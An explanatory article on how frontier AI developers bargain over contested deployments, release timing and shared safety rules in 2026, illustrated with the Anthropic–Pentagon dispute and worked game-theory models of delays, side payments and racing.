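# Bargaining among AI developers over contested deployments of frontier systems

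## Who bargains, over what, and the basic ideas

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They compete for customers but also have reasons to agree on which uses to refuse, when to release a new model and which safety rules to share. They bargain mainly over contested deployments, which are releases or uses of a model that at least one developer, customer or government disputes.

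One such dispute, in 2026, was between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). The department wanted to use Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic insisted on keeping some usage limits in its contract, and in March the government declared the company a supply chain risk, a status that let it stop contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court twice, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September. It was still contesting the loss in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even the judge who ruled for Anthropic left the military free to choose another provider.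 Anthropic's position therefore depended partly on rivals that were not involved in the dispute.

### The parties

Five American companies matter most: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, which the press also calls SpaceXAI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, a customer refused by one developer can find a near substitute elsewhere, and a developer that waits may lose its lead.

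The five differ in how much they want to agree. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Musk has endorsed a slower pace in general terms.

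Outsiders also affect the result. Customers can buy elsewhere, and governments, which are customers too, can also write laws and sponsor or block an agreement. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relayed a report that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, and that the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

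Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are harder to bring into a deal. Once such a model is released, its maker cannot take it back or supervise its use. According to the same account, many of these makers, along with Meta, will probably stay outside SAFA's first round of evaluations. Some companies outside the talks also distrust the motives of those inside. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he did not object to guardrails themselves and that the dispute was over who writes them.

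### Three objects of bargaining

The Pentagon case is about *permitted uses*. A developer and a customer negotiate over what the customer may do with a model, and rival developers matter mainly as alternative suppliers. The result is a set of contract terms, so the two sides at least know what they have agreed to.

*The release of a particular model* usually involves no bargaining with a customer. A developer decides alone whether a finished model is safe enough to sell, but its decision depends on what it expects its rivals to do in the meantime. According to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a blog sceptical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, probably giving up a good part of a several-month lead.

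*Shared rules on safety or pace* would apply to several developers at once. SAFA's planners want common practices for testing models before deployment, reporting incidents and accrediting auditors. Rules on pace go further. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Its opposite, racing, means developing or releasing as fast as possible because rivals may do so first. Pace is harder to observe than release, because a launch is public but a developer can withhold a model from sale while training its successor in private.

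A shared rule can also settle release decisions in advance. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers who accepted such a rule would bargain once, over the thresholds and the tests, instead of guessing at each other's intentions with every new model.

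### Explicit and tacit bargaining

In explicit bargaining, the parties talk, exchange proposals and can write down what they agree on. The standards body came out of such talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dated the private discussions to before mid-September 2026. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

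A written agreement may not be firm. OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with six governments, promising some independent testing and early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had yet explained how the signatories would enforce the agreement, and that Google and Meta had not signed.

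Tacit bargaining takes place without explicit proposals. A company makes a public promise or takes a public step, and its rivals match it, ignore it or do the opposite. A pledge serves as an offer, and a matching pledge as an acceptance. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to admitting embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems. He made the commitment without waiting for rivals to do the same, but called on governments to require it of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said his company would follow Anthropic's lead, Business Today reported.

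An acceptance like this may cover only part of the offer. Amodei's plan had two further steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination between governments worldwide. Altman matched the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither man had endorsed the full plan. The two companies also never agreed on a written definition of "employee-like access". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi later judged that the laboratories were letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

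Rivals can also match a practice without any announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The evidence is his own recollection, and thezvi suspected that some candidates name the practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

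Developers can coordinate in many ways between silently matching each other's decisions and signing an agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers who find dangerous capabilities in a model, describes four. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree collectively to pause under stated conditions, or submit to a single auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests. Under the fourth arrangement, the law would require the tests and the pause. Competition law gives developers a reason to prefer less explicit methods. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the laboratories that working with competitors could bring antitrust scrutiny.

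### The terms of a deal

A car pool illustrates five terms that recur in any account of bargaining. Ana and Ben work in the same office and drive there separately, which costs them £10 a day each. If Ben drove them both, the detour would raise his cost to £12 and Ana would pay nothing.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets while there is no deal, which here is a £10 journey alone. The *surplus* is how much better off the parties are in total with a deal than without one. Ana and Ben now spend £20 between them and would spend £12 with a deal, so the surplus is £8. But Ben would lose £2 by agreeing, so Ana has to offer him a *side payment*, something given to a party in return for its agreement. Any sum between £2 and £10 leaves both better off.

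Now a colleague offers Ana a permanent seat for £7 a day, so Ben can no longer hope for more than £7. The colleague's offer is Ana's *outside option*, which is what a party gets by leaving the talks for good and dealing with someone else. Ana might also say she will give up her parking permit if Ben promises to drive every weekday. This is a *conditional commitment*, a promise that binds only if the other side does, or refrains from doing, a stated thing.

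Among developers, side payments can take the form of computing power, access or technology as well as money. The other terms keep their usual meanings. In the Pentagon case, the customer's outside option was another AI provider. The supply chain designation worsened Anthropic's disagreement point because, without a deal, the company stood to lose business with military contractors as well as the contract. In talks on pace, the disagreement point is a continued race.

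Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 came close to a conditional commitment. Two of its leaders, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, described a coordinated slowdown in which laboratories could verify that their rivals had stopped or slowed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such a condition protects a careful developer from losing ground to a rival that carries on. It can also make the promise empty. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic would never have to keep its word because at least one rival would always refuse.

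### Two payoff tables

Whether developers can rely on promises depends on what each gains by breaking one. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a finished model that may be unsafe. Without knowing the other's choice, each must decide whether to hold its model back or release it. The illustrative numbers below run from 4 (best outcome) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B releases |
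|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
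| **A releases** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though each could catch a hare alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each developer prefers joint restraint to being first to market, perhaps because it fears an accident more than it values a lead. Each developer's best reply is then to do whatever the other does, so joint restraint and joint release are both stable. The developers can get stuck in joint release, which is worse for both, merely because each doubts that the other will hold back.

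The remedies therefore differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains by releasing even when it is certain that B will wait, so better information about B does not help. The developers need an enforced penalty larger than the gain from releasing. If the numbers above are treated as amounts, a penalty of more than 1 on every release is enough. A penalty that falls only on a developer that releases while its rival waits turns the game into a stag hunt.

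In the stag hunt, A needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that B will hold back. If A puts that probability at *p*, A's average payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from waiting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from releasing, so waiting is better when *p* exceeds one half. The agreement might therefore require only embedded evaluators who could confirm B's conduct, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma their reports would matter only if a penalty followed.

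Observers disagree about whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) chose the first in its headline. In November, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, which is the concern of a player in a stag hunt. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a formal model of a two-player race that allows for both players racing and for a case named "Trust", in which both prefer to pause but fear exploitation.

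Public statements cannot settle the matter, because in both tables a developer gains when its rival holds back and so has reason to praise restraint. Steps that set a developer back are better evidence, if outsiders can verify the setback. OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic said it had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

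The developers may also have different payoffs. If B's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, B releases, and A then does better to release too, even if it would have preferred to wait.

### Timeline of 2026

- 3 March: the Secretary of War bars Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) records.
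- June: Anthropic raises the idea of a coordinated, verified slowdown.
- July: employees of frontier developers publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) covered, and Hassabis proposes a standards body.
- 27 August: a federal judge in California rules for Anthropic.
- 12 to 15 September: Amodei pledges embedded evaluators, Altman matches the pledge, and OpenAI confirms the talks on standards.
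- 25 September: a federal appeals court in Washington upholds Anthropic's exclusion under a different statute.
- 30 November: Anthropic discloses its training delay, and OpenAI calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people.
- 3 December: US officials and six companies set dates for carrying out the White House's AI accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

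## How bargaining theory predicts the terms of a deal

In the car pool, any payment from Ana to Ben between £2 and £10 leaves both better off than driving alone. Bargaining theory tries to predict which payment they will choose. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists long held that this depended on "bargaining ability", but they had no clear account of what that was. Later theorists based their predictions on what each party gets without a deal and how long each can wait.

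### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) described each possible deal by two numbers, the utility it gives to each party. Utility measures how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, including outcomes that are gambles. If getting nothing has utility 0, an even chance of a prize has half the utility of the prize. The unit is arbitrary. Doubling all of one party's utilities does not change its preferences, so it should not change the predicted deal.

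Nash then imposed three conditions. First, the parties never settle on a deal when another available deal would make both better off. Second, if their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally, because neither is the better negotiator. Third, removing deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice. If they would choose a delay of 7 months when anything up to 12 is possible, they still choose 7 if delays over 9 months become impossible.

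Only one rule meets all these requirements. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is what a party gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one. The product is larger when the parties split the same total gain more evenly. For example, gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give 9.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product gives each party exactly 1. No available deal can then give the two a total of more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set of imaginary deals whose totals also never exceed 2. In that set the parties must choose (1, 1), since it is the only equal deal that can't be improved for both. Removing the deals that aren't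 actually available doesn't change their choice.

When the parties can pay each other and each values money at its face value, the rule is simply that they choose the option with the largest total gain and divide that gain equally. Ana and Ben have a surplus of £8, so each should gain £4, which means Ana pays Ben £6.

### A joint delay without side payments

Two developers, A and B, are negotiating a joint delay of *m* months before either releases its next model. Both gain from extra time for safety work, but each month also costs them sales. They cannot pay each other. Measured from the disagreement point, their gains are:

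- A: 6*m* − *m*²/2
- B: 10*m* − *m*²/2

A's gain is largest at 6 months and B's at 10. Below 6 months both want a longer delay and above 10 both want a shorter one, so they disagree only about the range in between. The product of their gains is

(6*m* − *m*²/2)(10*m* − *m*²/2) = 60*m*² − 8*m*³ + *m*⁴/4.

It peaks where its derivative is zero:

120*m* − 24*m*² + *m*³ = *m*(*m*² − 24*m* + 120) = 0.

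The only solution between 6 and 10 is *m* = 12 − √24, or about 7.1 months. A then gains 17.4 and B gains 45.8.

The result lies closer to A's preference because A has less to gain from the deal. At 7.1 months, extending the delay reduces A's gain by about 1.1 per month, or 6.3%, and raises B's by about 2.9 per month, also 6.3%. The product of the two gains is largest when these percentages are equal.

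Now suppose that B's disagreement point improves by 20, perhaps because it has found a way to earn more while the race continues. B's gain from a deal becomes 10*m* − *m*²/2 − 20, and the condition for the maximum becomes

*m*³ − 24*m*² + 140*m* − 120 = 0.

The delay rises to about 7.5 months. B ends up with 47.0 instead of 45.8, a gain of only 1.2 from an improvement of 20 in its fallback. The gain is small because the parties can bargain only over the length of the delay, and each extra month harms A more and benefits B less than the one before.

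If side payments were allowed, the developers would choose the 8-month delay, which has the largest total gain, and share the total of 64 equally. B would pay A 16, leaving each with 32. If B's fallback then improved by 20, the surplus would shrink to 44 and B would pay only 6, keeping 42, which is 10 more than before. With either fallback, B does better without side payments, so it has a reason to oppose them even though they raise the total gain.

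Nash's answer also depends on his choice of conditions. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a different set of conditions leads to a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the delay example those maximums are 18 and 50, and the fractions match at exactly 7.5 months, where each developer gets about 94% of its best result. Switching to these conditions moves the prediction about as far as B's improved fallback did. The theory is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction in which a change will move the terms than for predicting the exact terms.

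### Alternating offers and patience

Nash's conditions leave out the negotiation itself. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) added another way to derive a solution, which models the steps of the talks as a game. The best-known model of this kind is in Rubinstein's (1982) *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. One party proposes a division of the surplus, and the other accepts or refuses. A party that refuses makes the next proposal, and the two can keep alternating without limit.

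Waiting is costly. A discount factor of 0.95 means that a party values 100 in the next round as much as 95 now. Let A's discount factor be 0.95 and B's 0.90, so that A is the more patient. Call A's share *x* when A proposes, and B's share *y* when B proposes. Neither offers the other more than it needs to accept, which is the value to the other of refusing and making its own proposal a round later:

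- when A proposes, B gets 1 − *x* = 0.90*y*
- when B proposes, A gets 1 − *y* = 0.95*x*

Substituting one equation into the other gives *x* = 0.10/0.145, or about 69%. In general, the party that proposes first gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is its discount factor and d₂ is the other party's. If B proposes first, A still gets about 66%, so patience matters much more here than proposing first. The advantage of proposing first disappears as the rounds become very short.

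The parties in this model agree at once, but the terms depend on how much waiting would hurt each of them, which both know. If each round costs a party a fixed sum instead of a percentage, the first proposer takes the whole surplus when its cost is lower, however small the difference. When its cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the other party's cost for one round.

*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* describes sessions in which the players had unequal discount factors. Learning and fairness influenced the results as well as rational calculation, and players tended to refuse offers they found unfair. A developer that demands 69% because it can wait may therefore get a refusal that the theory does not predict.

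Either developer may be better placed to wait in talks about a release. A leader with a popular model on sale earns more during the talks than a follower with nothing comparable to sell, but the follower's bargaining position improves as it catches up. Suppose a deal would bring the two a combined 100 a month, and without one the leader earns 40 and the follower 10. Splitting the surplus of 50 equally gives the leader 65 and the follower 35. Once the follower has caught up, each earns 25 without a deal, so they would split the 100 evenly. The follower therefore has a reason to stall, and the leader has a reason to settle while it is still ahead, even if it doesn't need the money soon.

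The leader and the follower can both foresee this, so the leader may have to concede part of the difference immediately. The concession will be smaller if the follower needs to raise money soon and cannot wait for its position to improve. If US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote, a lead could disappear before talks like those on the standards body finish.

Rivals also continue to compete while they talk. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds this to Rubinstein's framework by having the parties play a round of another game after every refusal. In the milder of two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a party that holds back alone loses 0.2 and its rival gains 0.6. Many outcomes are possible, and if the parties are patient enough, the first proposer may get only about 30% of the surplus instead of half. In that case, the first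 proposer holds back for a round whenever its rival refuses an offer, and the rival rewards this restraint in its next proposal. In the harsher version, a party that holds back alone loses 1.1 and its rival gains only 0.9. The rival's gain is too small to make up for that loss, so the parties agree at once on Rubinstein's terms.

Busch and Wen also found that delay is possible in their model even when both sides are rational and know each other's payoffs. If talks between developers drag on, that alone does not show that one of them is acting in bad faith or has misjudged the other.

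A party may also try to improve its terms by committing to a position in public. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting most such commitments, because a party that has called an offer final will usually want to keep bargaining if the other refuses it. A commitment is more credible if abandoning it would hurt the party that made it. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both parties visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. This shifted the advantage from the party making the offer to the party answering it.

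### When an outside option matters

The disagreement point is easy to misidentify because talks can fail to produce a deal in several ways. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares parties that settle because they are impatient with parties that settle because they fear a breakdown. In both cases the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes small, but the right disagreement point depends on the source of the pressure. An outside option has a different role, since a party receives it only by choosing to leave.

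| What happens without a deal | What counts | Effect on the terms |
|---|---|---|
| The talks drag on | Each party's income in the meantime | Sets the disagreement point, and patience earns a larger share |
| An outside event ends the talks | What each party gets afterwards | Sets the disagreement point, and patience matters little |
| A party walks out | That party's outside option | Sets a minimum for that party's share |

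The main result, in the last row, is that a party's outside option changes the deal only if it is better than what the party would get by staying in the talks. If it is worse, the threat to leave is not credible, because leaving would hurt the party that made the threat.

For example, Ana's colleague offers her a seat for £7 a day. If Ana and Ben would otherwise have settled on £6, the offer makes no difference, because Ana would pay £1 more by taking it. If the colleague had asked only £5, Ben would have had to match that price but not beat it. A common mistake is to treat the £7 seat as Ana's disagreement point. This would make the surplus £5, so each would gain £2.50 and Ana would pay Ben only £4.50.

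The same distinction applies to the joint delay. If B earns an extra 20 while the talks continue, the delay lengthens from 7.1 to 7.5 months. If B could get the 20 only by abandoning the talks, the delay would stay at 7.1 months, because B already gains 45.8 from it. If B's outside option were worth 48, A would have to accept a delay of 8 months, the shortest that gives B 48.

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found some support for this prediction, which performed well in a comparison with the conventional method of using outside options as disagreement payoffs. However, the prediction depends on when a party can leave. It holds when a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, as in most face-to-face talks. If a party can leave as soon as the other has refused its offer, which is closer to a quick deal by telephone, its claim that the offer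 is final may be credible.

### How private information defeats a good deal

So far, each party has known what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose instead that developer A wants B to hold back a model in return for a concession, such as access to computing power, and only B knows the smallest concession it would accept. That minimum is 10 with probability 0.6 and 30 with probability 0.4. A would gain 50 from the deal, minus the size of the concession, and can make only one, final offer.

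| A's offer | Chance that B accepts | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.6 × (50 − 10) = 24 |
| 30 | 100% | 50 − 30 = 20 |

A does better on average by offering 10, so the talks fail 40% of the time. When they fail, the two sides miss a deal that would have made them better off by 20 in total.

B cannot prevent this merely by explaining its needs. If saying it needed 30 were enough to get 30, B would say so even when it needed only 10. Evidence that B could not fake would work better, because A would offer 30 if it thought B was more likely than not to need that much.

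Allowing a further round does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a refusal were certain to bring an offer of 30 a month later. A rival that needed only 10, with a discount factor of 0.9 for the month, would then also refuse anything below 28 now, because 30 in a month would leave it 20 above its need, which is worth 18 today. Delay can become a way for a party to prove that it really does need more, because a party that would have gained from a smaller offer loses the most by waiting.

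A mediator could rescue this deal by fixing the concession at 30, which suits both parties whatever B's need is. This works because everyone knows that a surplus exists. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied the harder case in which the parties are unsure whether there is a surplus. A seller and a buyer each know only their own valuation of an object. Each valuation can take any value within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so either party may value the object more. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can then secure every mutually beneficial trade if each party is free to refuse and no outsider subsidises them.

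The proof covers every bargaining procedure because of the revelation principle. For any procedure, a trustworthy intermediary could ask both parties for their valuations, work out what each would have done under the procedure's rules, and impose the same outcome. Neither party would gain by lying to the intermediary. It is therefore enough to show that no set of rules based on honest reports can achieve every worthwhile trade.

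Myerson and Satterthwaite analyzed a case where the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The procedure with the largest average gain produces a trade only if the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.50 asks for about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.70 offers 0.55, so they fail to trade even though any price between 0.50 and 0.70 would have suited both. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but because these are the least valuable ones, the parties still obtain about 84% of the possible gains.

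Fixing the price in advance helps in some cases. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that at most half of the possible gains are lost if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median valuation. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, pointed out that when the price is set from outside, the impossibility disappears if a trade counts as missed only when both parties would have accepted that price. They also proved that the impossibility returns when the parties trade several units or several kinds of goods. Developers that negotiate over release dates, evaluators and computing power together face this harder case.

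Developers may well be unsure whether a surplus exists. A developer convinced that its model is safe may need more compensation for a delay than the delay is worth to its rivals, and the rivals cannot observe how convinced it is. Talks can therefore break down even when a mutually beneficial deal was available.

### Issues that cannot be divided

The parties can set a delay at any length, such as 7.1 months, but some disputes allow only a yes or a no. For example, a contract either permits a model's use in autonomous weapons or doesn't, unless the parties can agree on a narrower definition. Suppose A and B agree that only one of them should launch a product this year. The one that launches gains 20 and the other gains nothing, so multiplying their gains gives zero whichever one they choose.

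Nash got around this problem by allowing lotteries. A coin toss gives each party an expected gain of 10, and Nash accepted that a fair bargain might benefit only one of them. But the loser must still abide by the result, and a developer that loses the toss has a strong incentive to reopen the negotiation.

Trading one issue for another is often more practical. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Each set of objects is worth more to the person who receives it, so Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Developers could similarly exchange a concession on evaluators' access for one on release dates, if they value the two differently.

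The theory's predictions can weaken when the parties are dividing something that comes in units that can't be split, even small ones. In Rubinstein's model, if two equally patient parties must divide a dollar into whole cents and their discount factors are above 0.99, any division can result. Binmore and colleagues thought this would seldom matter in practice, because people usually judge sums of money more finely than the loss from a short delay.

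### Bargaining between a model's maker and its adapters

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) applies bargaining theory directly to AI. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose model and another firm, the adapter, adapts it to a particular field, such as law or medicine. The two first agree on how to share the revenue, which depends on the final performance. The developer then decides how much to invest in the general model, and the adapter decides how much to improve on it.

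Laufer and colleagues' main finding is that a firm may do better by taking less than all the revenue, even when it can dictate the terms. Suppose that revenue equals performance, and that raising performance by *a* costs the maker *a*² and the adapter half as much. If the maker takes all the revenue, the adapter invests nothing. The maker builds a model with performance 0.5, earns 0.5, spends 0.25 and is left with 0.25. If it takes two thirds instead, each firm contributes 1/3 to performance and revenue rises to 2/3. The maker receives 4/9, spends 1/9 and is left with 1/3. Laufer and colleagues also found that several standard bargaining solutions, including Nash's, have the firms share revenue even when one firm's costs are far higher than the other's.

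When the bargaining model includes many possible adapters, they fall into three groups. Contributors invest in improving the AI model before they sell it. Free-riders sell it as it is, because sales already cover their costs and further work would be unprofitable. Abstainers stay out. An adapter's bargaining power comes mainly from its ability to refuse a deal. Refusing deprives the maker of a market and, if there is only one adapter, may stop the maker from building the AI model at all.

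Bargaining between rivals differs from bargaining between a maker and an adapter, who need each other to produce something. Laufer and colleagues assume that the maker and the adapter both get nothing if they fail to agree, but rival developers can sell their models without a deal, and one may gain customers because the other has held back. Rivals also have no joint revenue to divide. Their surplus comes mainly from avoiding harm, and they may disagree about how large that harm would be. Laufer and colleagues also assume that costs are publicly known and present the bargaining solutions as recommendations for a good division, so their results are not forecasts of what firms will sign.

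### Assumptions that fit AI developers badly

Most of these models have two parties, and their predictions weaken quickly when more join. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-party version of alternating offers, devised by the economist Avner Shaked, in which all three must approve the division. Any division can be an equilibrium if the parties share a discount factor of at least one half. Frontier developers face a further complication because a deal among them does not need everyone's approval. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can set up a standards body without Meta, but each must consider what Meta will do if the body's standards don't bind it.

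The value of an additional party also depends on how the talks are organised. Suppose a seller has one item, which one buyer values at 1.5 and a second values at 1. If both buyers hear the seller's offers and respond with bids, the price approaches 1. If the seller has to telephone them one at a time, the price is about 0.75, the same as if the second buyer did not exist.

Nash also assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences. Developers lack this knowledge and have an incentive to mislead each other. If A, whose ideal delay is 6 months, persuaded B that its ideal was 5, Nash's rule would give a delay of about 6.1 months, almost exactly what A wants. A developer may not know its own payoff either, since that depends on the chance that its model will cause a disaster.

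Nash's paper also assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without its consent. But rival developers constantly affect each other's welfare by releasing models, cutting prices and hiring each other's staff. The disagreement point therefore depends on how they compete, and each can try to shift it before or during the talks.

Finally, these models treat an accepted offer as a binding contract. Pledges like Anthropic's and OpenAI's on embedded evaluators leave each company free to interpret its own promise, and even a precise promise may not hold without enforcement. In the joint-delay example, the developers agree on 7.1 months, but A would rather end the delay after 6. For about the last five weeks, A will keep to the agreement only if breaking it would leave A worse off than waiting.

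## What happens without a deal: models of the race

The joint-delay example took the disagreement point as given, but in practice it depends on the race that follows when talks fail. Race models calculate it by working out how fast the developers would go without a binding agreement and how likely a disaster would then be.

A worse race makes the surplus from a deal larger, but it need not change how the developers share it. If it would lower each developer's payoff from failed talks by 10, Nash's rule with side payments leaves the payment between them unchanged. The payment changes only when the worse race would hurt one developer more than the other.

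Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of finishing first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. In their model, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Real developers see each other's releases and change course, so a model needs to let them respond.

### A race against a safety threshold

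Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two developers that can change speed at any moment. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), and a year at full speed adds one unit of capability. Progress in safety adds *g* units a year, with *g* between 0 and 1, to the threshold of capability that people can handle safely.

The danger depends on the capability of the more capable developer. There is no risk unless this exceeds the threshold. Above the threshold, both developers face the same hazard rate, the chance of a disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

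As long as no disaster happens, a developer's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it adds and falls by β for each unit its rival adds. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

Now take two developers that are level with each other and with the threshold, and suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both pace, they move at speed *g* and run no risk. Their profits grow by *g*(α − β) a year. With a discount rate *r*, each developer's future profits are worth the following multiple of its current annual profit:

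1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year, but the hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. The multiple is then

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side of the simplified condition is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth it gives up. With α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worthwhile once the hazard rate reaches 0.15 a year, which is about a 14% chance of disaster each year.

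Where the developers end up depends on whether either would gain by departing from the pattern, as well as on how the two payoffs compare. Suppose both are pacing and A speeds up. B follows at once, so A gets almost no lead and gains only if joint racing has a higher payoff than joint pacing. Pacing therefore becomes stable at the same figure, 0.15.

However, it does not rule out racing. Suppose B will race whatever happens, and A has a small lead. If A holds at the threshold for a while, it escapes the hazard λ but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. B's progress harms A equally either way, so β drops out. Racing therefore remains stable up to a hazard of (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 in the example, or a 22% chance of disaster each year.

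| Hazard rate per year | Stable patterns for level developers | What a deal to pace adds for them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Racing only | Nothing, since both earn more by racing |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing | A way out of the race, if they would otherwise be in one |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing only | Little, if they would pace anyway |

The middle range is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma because each developer sees the other's moves and responds immediately, so neither can gain by surprising the other. Fudenberg and Koh show in an extension that pacing is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress until they deploy a model.

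The disagreement point in this range depends on what the developers expect each other to do if talks fail. With a hazard of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.4, pacing is worth 4 times a developer's current annual profit and racing is worth 3.3 times. An agreement is therefore worth about eight months' profit to each developer if both expect failed talks to end in a race, and nothing if both expect their rival to pace anyway.

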